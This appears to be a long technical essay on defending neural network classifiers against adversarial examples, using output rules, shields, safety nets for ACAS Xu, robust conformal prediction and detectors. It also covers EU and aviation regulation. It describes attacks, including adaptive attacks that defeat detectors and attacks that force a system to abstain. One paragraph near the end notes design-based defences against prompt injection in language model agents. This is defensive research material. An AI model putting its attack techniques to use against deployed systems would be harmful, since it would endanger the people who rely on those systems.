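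If no change of size ε could alter a classifier's prediction on any possible input, the classifier would have to give every image the same label, because any image can be turned into any other in steps of size ε. An output guarantee therefore does not eliminate adversarial examples, but it limits what they can make the system do.

### Shields and simple controllers

An advisory can be acceptable when it is issued but lead, a few seconds later, to a position from which no advisory is safe. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) checks the 45 networks together with the motion of the aircraft and finds the system unsafe. Katz and colleagues also noted that someone would still have to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

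A shield checks whether each action would lead the system toward an unsafe state, and replaces the action if so. Leino and colleagues point out that this requires a model of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions, which their own layer doesn't need.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres to stop. If the software makes ten decisions a second, the car travels 2 metres between them. A shield can let a network hold this speed while the nearest obstacle is at least 27 metres away, and brake when it is closer. Each decision then leaves enough room to brake at the next one, so the car never hits a stationary obstacle. The proof depends on the model being accurate. On ice, where the car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it would need 100 metres to stop.

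*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) explains that Jeannin and colleagues proved a certain set of aircraft advisories safe. The paper also analysed networks for vertical collision avoidance and found an unsafe case in which, after an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, a network issued an advisory to descend at that rate. A shield that used the proven set could block such an advisory.

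In the Simplex arrangement, the fallback is a complete second controller. The network normally runs the system, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A switch hands over control before the system leaves the region from which the simple controller can recover. The simple controller can be slow and cautious because it seldom has to act. Engineers must verify the simple controller, the switch and the model of the surroundings, but not the network.

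### A safety net for collision avoidance

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) tested a related arrangement in which the fallback is a table of correct answers. They used simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems, whose original tables give the right advisory at every point of a grid of possible measurements. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the right advisory wherever a network got it wrong. In use, the system checks this smaller table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

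| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points, all networks together | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the table of exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per advisory on a desktop processor | 0.02 ms | 0.05 ms |

Both systems would fit on a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory, and the standards call for a new advisory only about once a second. A worse network would need a larger table.

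The answer is guaranteed to be correct only at the grid points, and the system rounds each measurement to the nearest one. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the intruder's direction. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, so the system treats an intruder 4° to one side as straight ahead.

The original safety net, which Damour and colleagues built for ACAS Xu in 2021, did cover the points between. They divided the possible measurements into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to find the boxes in which the network agreed with the table throughout. They put the rest in the safety net. But they considered only one speed for each aircraft, and only cases where vertical separation was already lost.

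The real systems are also much larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with about 54,000 in their version.

A safety net also requires someone to already know the right answer at every grid point. Nobody has a table of these answers for photographs, since there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR-10 size. Even a perfect copy of such a table would repeat any wrong answers in it.

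### When does the rule apply?

To enforce a rule, the system must be able to tell from the input whether the precondition holds. For the aircraft rule, this takes a few comparisons. It is harder for a car with the rule that if a stop sign is present, the system must not report that there is no sign. The car's input is a list of pixel values, and the classifier's task is to determine whether they show a stop sign. If the system uses the classifier's answer as the precondition, stickers that make the classifier miss the sign also switch off the rule. If it uses a second classifier, the attacker has to fool both, but adversarial examples that fool one network often fool another.

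The aircraft rule only partly avoids this problem, because its precondition is about the measurements, not the aircraft themselves. If an intruder is 1,790 feet away and the system measures 1,801, the rule doesn't apply. If the system detects a nonexistent aircraft 1,600 feet ahead, the rule prevents it from advising "clear of conflict", so it orders an unnecessary turn, possibly towards real traffic.

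Christensen and colleagues assume that all the aircraft carry ADS-B, a system that broadcasts an aircraft's position, so a fault in one aircraft could make another's rule fail. In all these cases, the aircraft may collide even though the formal guarantee holds, because the guarantee is only that the output satisfies Q whenever the measured numbers satisfy P.

### Making the precondition more reliable

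If the engineer knows how large a sensor's errors can be, she can widen the rule's precondition. For example, if the measured distance is never wrong by more than 50 feet, she can apply the rule to measurements from 1,450 to 1,850 feet. The rule then covers every intruder that is actually between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and some outside that range. This doesn't help against an attacker who can make the sensor report any distance.

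Another option is to get the precondition from an independent source. A map of stop signs, or a radio transmitter at the junction, could indicate a sign without using the camera. If the camera and the map each miss one sign in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same sign only one time in a million. But a map may not show a new sign, and a single source of interference can cause errors in several sensors, as the University of Florida team found with its projected patterns. If the rule applies whenever either source reports a sign, the car will also stop for false alarms from either one.

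The engineer can also write rules about actions without relying on the system to recognise anything. Francobaldi and Lombardi's rule that certain labels must never appear together applies to every input, so its precondition is always true. The same is true of a fixed upper limit on the dose a medical system may recommend. The braking rule needs the distance to the nearest obstacle but not its class, so the car would stop for a pedestrian even if the classifier labelled her a postbox. The rule still relies on a distance sensor, which striped patterns can mislead.

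Such rules are easier to enforce but often protect against less. The braking rule won't stop the car at a stop sign when the road ahead looks clear, even if another car is about to cross. The engineer could make the car slow down at every junction on its map, with or without a sign. A missed stop sign would then be less dangerous, but every journey would take longer.

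## What can statistical guarantees and abstention add?

An output rule limits what a system can do, but an answer that the rule permits can still be wrong. To reduce that risk, the system can return several possible answers, with a known chance that the right one is among them, or decline to answer when an input looks suspicious.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the scores of any trained classifier into a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. It is post-hoc, so the classifier's weights stay as they are. Suppose the engineer wants 95% coverage and has 999 labelled images that the network didn't see in training. The usual procedure is:

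1. For each of these calibration images, compute a score for how badly the network's output fits the correct class, such as 1 minus the softmax confidence in that class.
2. Sort the 999 scores from lowest to highest and take the 950th as the threshold, $q$.
3. For a new image, compute the score of every class and return all the classes that score $q$ or less.

If $q$ is 0.9, the set includes every class to which the network gives a confidence of at least 10%. If the network gives an image 70% for "cat", 25% for "dog" and 5% for "deer", the set is "cat or dog".

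Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, give the position of the threshold for $n$ calibration images and an allowed error rate α as

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 1000 \times 0.95 \rceil = 950 .$$

The formula uses $n+1$ because it counts the new image along with the 999 calibration images. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its correct class is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. In that case the score is no higher than $q$, and the correct class is in the set. This argument doesn't require the network to be accurate, and a poor network gets the same coverage with larger sets.

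### What the 95% promises

The proof assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) defines this as their joint distribution staying the same whatever their order. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition.

Even then, the guarantee is only an average over all inputs. Suppose 4% of a hospital's patients have a rare tumour. The sets could leave out the correct diagnosis for all of them and for about 1% of the other patients, and coverage would still be 95%.

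The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) gives the distribution of the true coverage that individual calibration sets produce. With 999 calibration images and a target of 95%, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, so a particular system may have a true coverage of 94%.

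The 95% coverage guarantee is an average over all images, so it doesn't apply to single-class sets on their own. This matters if an engineer lets the system act whenever the set contains a single class and passes every other case to a person. If half the images get a single class and the other half get all ten, coverage can be 95% overall even though the system is wrong on 10% of the images it acts on, because a set of all ten classes always includes the correct one.

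### Coverage under attack

An attacker breaks exchangeability by altering the new image but not the calibration images. She also picks the change that most raises the correct class's score, so the rank of that score among the calibration scores is no longer random. If she can push it above $q$ on every image, coverage falls to zero.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) reports 87.8% coverage on CIFAR-10 under PGD, against a target of 90%. The drop was small, but so was the ℓ2 budget, at 0.03, about a seventeenth of the usual 0.5. In a simulated game, where a network predicted a range for the players' total reward, coverage was 74.5% instead of the intended 90% under the single-step fast gradient sign method, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04.

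The remedy is to make the sets larger. For each class, the system replaces the score of the received image $x$ with a lower bound on the score of every image within ε:

$$\underline{s}(x, y) \le \min_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} s(x', y).$$

If the attacker moved the image by at most ε, the original is one of those images, so the bound is no higher than the original's score. Every class in the original image's set is therefore also in the altered image's set, so the promised coverage holds again. The methods differ in how they find the bound.

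Gendler and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially robust conformal prediction*, used randomized smoothing. With noise of standard deviation σ, they replaced the score with

$$\tilde{s}(x,y) = \Phi^{-1}\big(\text{average of } s(x + \text{noise},\, y)\big),$$

which an alteration of ℓ2 length ε can shift by at most ε/σ. The system therefore only has to raise the threshold by ε/σ. But nobody can compute the average exactly, and the original guarantee ignored the error from estimating it with a sample. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) corrected this, at the cost of much larger sets.

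Jeary and colleagues instead computed the bound with a neural network verifier. The verifier can run on each new image or only on the calibration images. In the second case, it finds the worst score that an attack could produce on each calibration image, which raises the threshold. The table gives coverage under PGD and the average number of classes in a set. The target coverage was 90%, and the ℓ2 budget was 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the other datasets.

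| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8%, 1.7 classes | 89.0%, 6.7 | 88.6%, 38.2 |
| Smoothing, corrected | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
| Smoothing, corrected and tuned on extra data | 98.3%, 8.4 | 92.5%, 26.4 | 93.1%, 90.6 |
| Verifier on each new image | 98.6%, 4.5 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 95.8%, 72.5 |
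| Verifier on the calibration images | 99.5%, 5.0 | 98.3%, 23.7 | 96.5%, 77.8 |

Corrected smoothing returned every class for every image, so its sets always included the right class but were useless. The verifier did better, but protecting against a tiny change still more than doubled the size of the CIFAR-10 sets. It also took about 7 seconds per image on the CIFAR-100 network, and Jeary and colleagues expect it to fail on large networks.

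The comparison may understate how well smoothing performs, because the noise σ was only twice the budget ε, which makes the correction ε/σ large. Zargarbashi and colleagues claim that smoothing generally gives smaller sets than verifiers. The ranking probably depends on the budget, the network and how many noisy copies the system can process.

### Newer robust sets

Massena and colleagues trained networks whose outputs provably can't change faster than a known rate. The lower bound is then the ordinary score minus a fixed amount, which takes almost no time to compute. On ImageNet, with a 90% coverage target and an ℓ2 budget of 0.02, their sets averaged 111 of the 1,000 classes and covered 97.4% of the images. A competing smoothing method returned all 1,000 classes. It was so slow that they ran it with only 500 images for calibration and testing combined, but with that many images their own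 method still averaged 118.5 classes. However, engineers can't add their method to an ordinary network.

Massena and colleagues also offer a way to keep the small ordinary sets and measure how far an attack could lower their coverage. Using a second labelled collection, the engineer checks for each image whether the correct class would stay in the set under every change within the budget. The resulting limit holds for all budgets at once, with high probability. Massena and colleagues also found a mistake in a similar limit published by Gendler and colleagues, which a later paper had repeated. A proof protects against unknown attacks only if it is correct, and researchers in this small field have already had to repair two proofs.

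Zargarbashi and colleagues reduced the number of noisy copies that smoothing needs to one per image. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), their main point of comparison, needs at least 70 to 110 copies for similar sets. As in ordinary smoothing, an alteration of length $r$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}$ of the coverage by at most $r/\sigma$, so the engineer calibrates for a higher coverage than she needs. To keep 95% coverage under changes of length 0.25 with σ = 0.5, she calibrates for 98.4%, using the 985th of the 999 scores instead of the 950th. This guarantee is also an average over the noise, so an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed. The system must therefore draw fresh noise that the attacker can't predict.

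*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lists several other variants. One, by Ghosh and colleagues, has a guarantee that covers only a stated share of alterations drawn at random from a known distribution. That could suit a noisy sensor, but an attacker doesn't choose changes at random.

### Detecting altered inputs

A classifier that abstains needs a way to decide which inputs to refuse. Many researchers have tried to build detectors that recognise adversarial examples, assuming this is easier than classifying them correctly.

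Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. They used three threat models: an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the defender trained it but has no access to it. Six detectors did significantly worse than their designers believed even against the attacker who didn't know about them. Against the attacker with full knowledge, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

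One detector, based on the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network, caught 99% of the examples made by simple attacks, but only 81% of those from a stronger attack, and it flagged 28% of unaltered images. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the network and the detector together by treating "altered" as one more class to avoid. The attack succeeded completely, and the changes to the images were still invisible.

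Another detector relied on a statistical difference between adversarial and real digits. The difference came from the border pixels, which are nearly always black in the digit dataset until an attack changes them. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference disappeared there.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector would give us a good classifier. Call a detector robust on an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. One can turn it into a classifier that never rejects an input it could have labelled:

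1. Run the detector on the received image. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search for another image within ε/2 that it accepts, and return the label of that one.

If an attacker has moved $x$ by at most ε/2, the search always finds an image, because $x$ itself is within ε/2 of the received image and the detector accepts $x$. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from $x$, and the detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance. The new classifier is therefore right on every version of $x$ within ε/2. Similarly, a code that can detect two errors in a message can correct one.

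The search may take far too long to run, so this isn't a practical classifier, but it helps test whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector supposedly kept 75% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, counting rejection of an altered image as a success. That would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, when the best known classifier had 30%. Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any known. Most of these detectors had never been tested against an adaptive attack.

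This doesn't prove the 12 claims false, because unlimited computing time at prediction might help. Tramèr doubts it, since the evidence suggests robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computation. Results for certified defences, which can't be exaggerated, fit his theorem closely. A certified classifier kept 39% accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector kept 37% against perturbations up to twice as large (8/255).

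Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects any image with a differently classified neighbour within ε/2. So abstention can roughly double the perturbation budget that a system withstands, but it still requires a robust classifier.

### Flagging single outputs in aerospace

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector for aircraft systems that treats the network as a black box. The detector makes 1,000 copies of an input, adds a small random change to each, and counts how many the network assigns to the same class as the original. If the count is above a threshold, the system accepts the output. Otherwise it flags the output for a human expert. The idea is that an adversarial example lies in a small region of misclassified inputs, so many of its neighbours get a different class. The procedure resembles randomized smoothing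 but comes with no proven guarantee. The engineer sets the threshold and the size of the random changes separately for each class, using real images and images altered with PGD.

On two CIFAR-10 networks, DEM flagged 86% to 99% of altered images, depending on the class. It also flagged 1% to 50% of genuine images that the network had classified correctly. Frogs were the easiest class and cats the hardest. Another method, LID, flagged fewer genuine images but only 30% to 57% of the altered ones.

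The altered images came from PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005, about a sixth of the usual one, and Katz and colleagues report no adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about DEM could average the gradient over random copies to look for an image that gets the same label as most of its neighbours. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated used a similar idea. It switched off random parts of the network and flagged inputs whose predictions varied, and it caught 95% of altered CIFAR-10 images when the attacker didn't know about it. DEM's detection rates are therefore best read as upper limits.

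Katz and colleagues say that the results for some classes are good enough to meet aerospace rules, but that the results as a whole are not. Even the claim about single classes seems too strong. The official guidance they cite allows the most serious failures at a rate of at most one per billion hours of operation. The largest class in their test had 547 altered images, so even a perfect score would only have shown that the miss rate was below about 0.5%.

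### Checking robustness while the system runs

A verifier can use a proof instead of the random copies. *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-Time Certification of Local Robustness* recommends running a series of checks on each input. A fast, conservative check can prove some inputs safe, and another fast check can find a nearby image that the classifier labels differently. An exact check decides the remaining cases, which is slow but was rarely necessary in two case studies.

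Because the check is exact, the system never raises an alarm about a robust input. The paper stresses this because an autonomous vehicle should switch to its emergency mode as seldom as possible. But many harmless inputs aren't robust. For the standard CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy, every correctly classified test image has a differently classified image within 8/255, so an exact check at that distance would flag them all. The top RobustBench network of 2024 loses about 20 points of accuracy under attack, so an exact check, if anyone could run one on a network of that size, would still flag about a fifth or more of all unaltered images even though the network classifies them correctly.

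A system should also refuse inputs that belong to none of its classes. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein) adds a small certified network that estimates the probability that an image belongs to the task. If that estimate provably stays below 10% under any small change to the image, a ten-class system's confidence stays below 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1, or 19%. The main classifier can have any design and loses almost no accuracy. The method doesn't prevent an altered picture of a cat from being misclassified when cats are one of the classes.

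### What false alarms cost

Averaged over the ten classes, DEM flagged about 27% of genuine images and 92% of altered ones. Suppose a service with those rates handles 10,000 images a day, 10 of them altered by attackers, and a reviewer needs two minutes for each flagged image. The table compares this service with one whose detector also flags about 92% of altered images but only 1% of genuine ones.

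| | 27% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine images flagged per day | 2,697 | 100 |
| Altered images flagged per day | 9 | 9 |
| Reviewing time per day | 90 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Share of flagged images that are altered | 1 in 294 | 1 in 12 |

At 27%, the service needs more than eleven full-time reviewers to catch nine attacks a day. Reviewers who see nearly 300 harmless images for each altered one may stop looking carefully, and then the whole system would fall short of the detector's 92%.

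Review also takes time that some systems don't have. A radiologist can look at a flagged scan the next morning, but a car approaching a junction has to act at once, so its designers need a fallback that is safe without human review.

### Forcing the system to abstain

An attacker may want the system to abstain. Causing an abstention is usually easier than causing a wrong answer, because she only has to make the input look suspicious. She could make a car brake in fast traffic, or enlarge a conformal set until it is useless. She could also upload 5,000 images a day that she knows the detector will flag. If each takes two minutes to review, they would add 167 hours of work a day, and rushed reviewers might miss an altered image that matters to her.

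The usual tests of detectors count rejecting an altered image as a success, as do Tramèr's definition and the papers he examined. That is reasonable if a rejected image only takes two minutes of someone's time. If abstention does serious harm, the system succeeds only when it still gives the right answer, so its success rate under attack is its ordinary robust accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly under attack.

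## When is an output guarantee preferred to robustness training?

An engineer can retrain a fragile classifier to resist attacks, or leave it unchanged and limit what the system does with the classifier's answers. Such limits work well when the engineer can write a rule that prevents serious harm and the system can reliably detect when the rule applies. Recognition tasks such as reading road signs rarely meet both conditions, so the classifier's robustness matters more for them.

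### The case for an output rule

Robustness training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, and a network trained to resist small pixel changes may do worse than an ordinary one in fog. An output rule holds for input changes of any size or kind, including those caused by a large sticker, a broken sensor or a newly invented attack.

But a rule restricts the output only where its precondition holds, which may be almost nowhere. The ACAS Xu networks accept distances up to 60,760 feet, any direction and heading, own speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. The rule about an intruder directly ahead applies to this share of the possible measurements:

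$$\frac{300}{60760}\times\frac{0.12}{2\pi}\times\frac{\pi-3.10}{2\pi}\times\frac{220}{1100}\times\frac{240}{1200}\approx 2.5\times 10^{-8},$$

or about one part in 40 million. Real encounters aren't spread evenly over the measurements, so this isn't the share of encounters in which the rule matters. Everywhere else, though, the rule permits any answer.

An output rule also needs no retraining. Adversarial training takes far more computation than ordinary training, and the engineer has to repeat it whenever she replaces the model. A correcting layer needs only the input and the scores, so she can add it to a classifier bought from a supplier. Its guarantee still holds if the supplier changes the weights, while a verifier's proof applies only to the weights it was made for. Leino and colleagues tried training a network together with their layer and found no clear advantage over adding the layer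 after training.

An output guarantee requires someone to write the rules, which takes work, and experts can get them wrong. One ACAS Xu rule forbade behaviour that the people who wrote it later accepted. Enforcing that rule would have reordered scores for little or no benefit.

Enforcing a rule provably preserves accuracy if the rule permits the right answer. One ACAS Xu rule allows only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" in certain situations. If the network answers "strong right" in those situations, any correction must change the top advisory. Leino and colleagues measured no loss of accuracy partly because none of their test inputs broke this rule, although such inputs exist. The correction removes an unsafe answer if the rule is right, but a wrong rule can make the layer turn right answers into wrong ones even without an attacker. Still, an engineer can fix a bad rule once she finds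 it, whereas she can't easily recover the clean accuracy that a network usually loses in robustness training.

A layer that only reorders scores takes about as long on a huge network as on a small one. This advantage over verifiers is least useful on large networks, which are the hardest to verify. Classifiers tend to be large when they process raw data such as photographs, and a program can't easily tell from a photograph whether a rule's precondition holds. The main exceptions are rules that always apply, such as a maximum dose. The ACAS Xu networks, by contrast, are small enough for verifiers to check the rules on them directly.

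The last argument is that people can audit a rule. An auditor can read a few inequalities and the short program that enforces them, but she can't usefully read 24 million weights. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers should trace requirements to code and back. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that neural networks break this traceability, because their behaviour comes from a training process and weights that the requirements don't specify. The program that enforces a rule is ordinary code, so developers can trace and test it in the usual way. An audit can show that the program enforces the rule, but someone who knows about flying still has to judge whether the rule prevents collisions.

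### The case against relying on one

Many expert safety rules describe only what a classifier should not do, as Leino and colleagues note, so a permitted answer can still be wrong. Robustness training can make the right answer more likely, which these rules are not designed to do.

Most perception tasks also lack a usable rule. For example, a system could enforce the rule "If the scan shows a malignant tumour, never answer benign" only if it could already tell whether a scan shows a malignant tumour.

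Fallbacks also interrupt the system's normal job. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and its monitor wrongly triggers the emergency brake on one decision in 10,000. That is 3.6 false alarms an hour. Limiting them to one per 1,000 hours of driving would require a monitor that is wrong on only one decision in 36 million. Successive camera frames look alike, so false alarms would come in bursts and the car would make fewer separate stops than there are false alarms. Designers may be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive until the car is pleasant to drive, which would remove some of the protection.

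Whether robustness training reduces false alarms depends on what the monitor checks. A robust network should trigger fewer alarms if the monitor checks that the answer is stable near the input, but it may trigger more if the monitor checks an output rule, because robust networks make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

These objections show that rules have limits, but robustness training can't replace them. The best network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard still misclassifies about a quarter of test images under attack. An engineer who must show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion hours can't use that result as evidence.

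### The four approaches compared

| Approach | What it promises | For which inputs | Cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness training | Fewer errors under attack, without proof | Mainly changes like those used in training | Much more computation in training, and usually more errors on unaltered inputs | Many inputs even within the budget, and other kinds of change |
| Certificates | The prediction can't change (with smoothing, at a stated statistical confidence) | Every change within a stated distance of one input | Slow checks or many noisy copies, and often lower accuracy | Larger or different changes, and answers that are stable but wrong |
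| Output rules | The output obeys the rule | Every input whose measured values meet the precondition | Someone must write a correct rule; corrections can be fast or slow, depending on the rule | Wrong answers that the rule permits, and false measurements |
| Abstention | The system acts on fewer wrong answers, usually without proof | Inputs that the detector finds suspicious | Reviewers' time, or loss of service | Attacks that look normal to the detector, and attackers who want the system to abstain |

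### An aircraft advisory

Output rules suit a collision-avoidance system well because it has few inputs and few possible advisories, and experts can say which advisories are unacceptable in a given position. Such a system also needs protection, since 36 of the 45 original ACAS Xu networks broke at least one rule that applied to them.

The original rule about an intruder directly ahead applies too late to prevent most collisions, so the engineer should first make it apply earlier. Covering intruders up to 19,400 feet away would give the aircraft about ten seconds, enough for a strong turn to move it about 2,500 feet sideways. She should also widen the rule to allow for sensor errors, and add rules about direction. One of the ten rules in *Reluplex* requires "strong right" when a nearby intruder approaches from the left.

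She then has to enforce the rules on the final, averaged advisory. She can also add a safety net for the regions where a verifier finds that the networks disagree with the original table. The system can abstain only if a simple, verified controller can take over.

Adversarial training would add little here, because the inputs are five measurements and a small change in one of them sometimes should change the advisory. A false position broadcast is a more serious attack, since it could give the network, the rule and the stored table wrong inputs at once. The aircraft therefore needs a second source of position data, such as radar, as well as the output rules and the verification.

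### A traffic-sign classifier

A traffic-sign classifier has no comparable rule, because the car usually has to recognise a stop sign to know that one is there. Rules about the car's actions can still help. The car can brake for any obstacle in its path, approach every mapped junction slowly, and ignore a speed-limit reading above the legal maximum for that type of road. If the classifier misread a stop sign in a town as "speed limit 80", the speed rule would keep the car from accelerating but wouldn't make it stop. A map can help the car stop there, even if someone has put a bag over the sign.

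The classifier has to handle the rest, so robustness training is more useful here than in the aircraft. The engineer should train on stickers and patches as well as small pixel changes, and check that this training hasn't made the classifier worse in fog or rain.

The engineer can also account for one error being worse than the other. If missing a stop sign is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down for nothing, the car should slow down whenever the probability of a stop sign exceeds 1/1001, or about 0.1%. An attacker then has to push the network's confidence in "stop" below 0.1%, rather than just give another class a higher score. This is often possible with an undefended network, because attacks tend to produce very confident errors, but it should be harder with a robust one. The threshold works only if the network's confidence matches how often it is right, which the engineer has to check on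 real roads. It will also make the car slow down needlessly more often.

Certificates fit this case badly because a sticker changes some pixels by far more than the usual certified distance, and randomized smoothing is too slow for a moving car. When the classifier's output is uncertain, the car should slow down and classify the next few frames rather than brake hard, which is itself dangerous in traffic.

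The designers therefore need to combine robustness training for the sign classifier with an independent source, such as a map, and limits on the car's actions. Even together, these don't guarantee that the car will stop at an unmapped sign that an attacker has disguised. That risk may be tolerable, given how rarely stickers worked on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested, but the designers have to estimate it.

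Designers of language model agents, which read text and operate other software, have also begun to restrict what an agent may do instead of relying on the model to resist malicious text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes one such design. The restrictions make the agent less useful because they also block or complicate some legitimate tasks.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

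Article 15 of the AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems and covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs (European Commission, *Article 15*). Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which developers may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans. The cybersecurity paragraph covers adversarial examples and requires developers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them.

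The article requires the system to be resilient but sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. Robustness training is one way to meet this requirement, and an output rule or a detector might also meet it if it suited the risk. However, developers probably can't rely on a fallback that takes over all the time, because the article also requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life.

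*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies legal and technical shortcomings in these provisions and is meant to inform the standards that will specify the details. One draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, would provide criteria for judging whether a measure deals adequately with a vulnerability such as adversarial examples. It went out for formal comment in May 2026 and is listed for publication in January 2027.

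According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 gives developers more time to meet the Act's high-risk duties, which now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

### What aviation authorities ask for

For aircraft, the Act works through aviation law. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded to the part of the Act that contains Article 15 by proposing detailed specifications (NPA 2025-07). A September conference paper, EASA (2026), describes an approach that requires both a robust model and an assured system. Under this approach, applicants should show that the model has the required robustness and link that evidence to the safety assessment of the whole system.

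EASA would also match the amount of evidence to how much people rely on the AI. A tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This applies to tools rather than onboard equipment, but the reasoning favours output checks. A rule that only excludes "clear of conflict" would still fall well short of full verification.

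The agency's latest draft guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, was open for comment until 12 August 2026. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Such a system can't rely on passing doubtful cases to a person. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* reports that ED-324, a dedicated aviation standard for AI, has a target date of December 2026.

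Developers still have to turn these aims into requirements for a particular network. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on how to do this. The limited guidance also affects output rules, because the quality of a precondition depends on how well the engineer describes the conditions in which the system will operate.

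The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a plan for developing ways to assure the safety of AI in aviation, in 2024. The roadmap sets no robustness score for a model to reach. According to Katz and colleagues, who built the DEM detector, both agencies hold that conventional software guidance such as DO-178 doesn't apply to neural networks.

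That guidance grades software from level E up to level A, which is for software whose failure may kill people. Katz and colleagues report that researchers had discussed certifying networks to levels D and C, including one that reads runway signs, but that nobody had reached level A by 2024. An output rule might help if a program certified to level A could contain the dangerous failures of a network certified to a lower level. It is unlikely to be enough alone. Christensen and colleagues cite a review of certification methods, which found that formal verification, monitoring during use and restrictions on a system's design each meet only some of the objectives, and that no single method is enough at every level.

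### NIST's taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* in 2025. The guidance is voluntary, so it requires neither a robust model nor an assured system. The main defences it discusses against altered inputs are adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which mostly concern the model. It also lists loss of availability among an attacker's possible aims, so forcing a system into its fallback can count as an attack.
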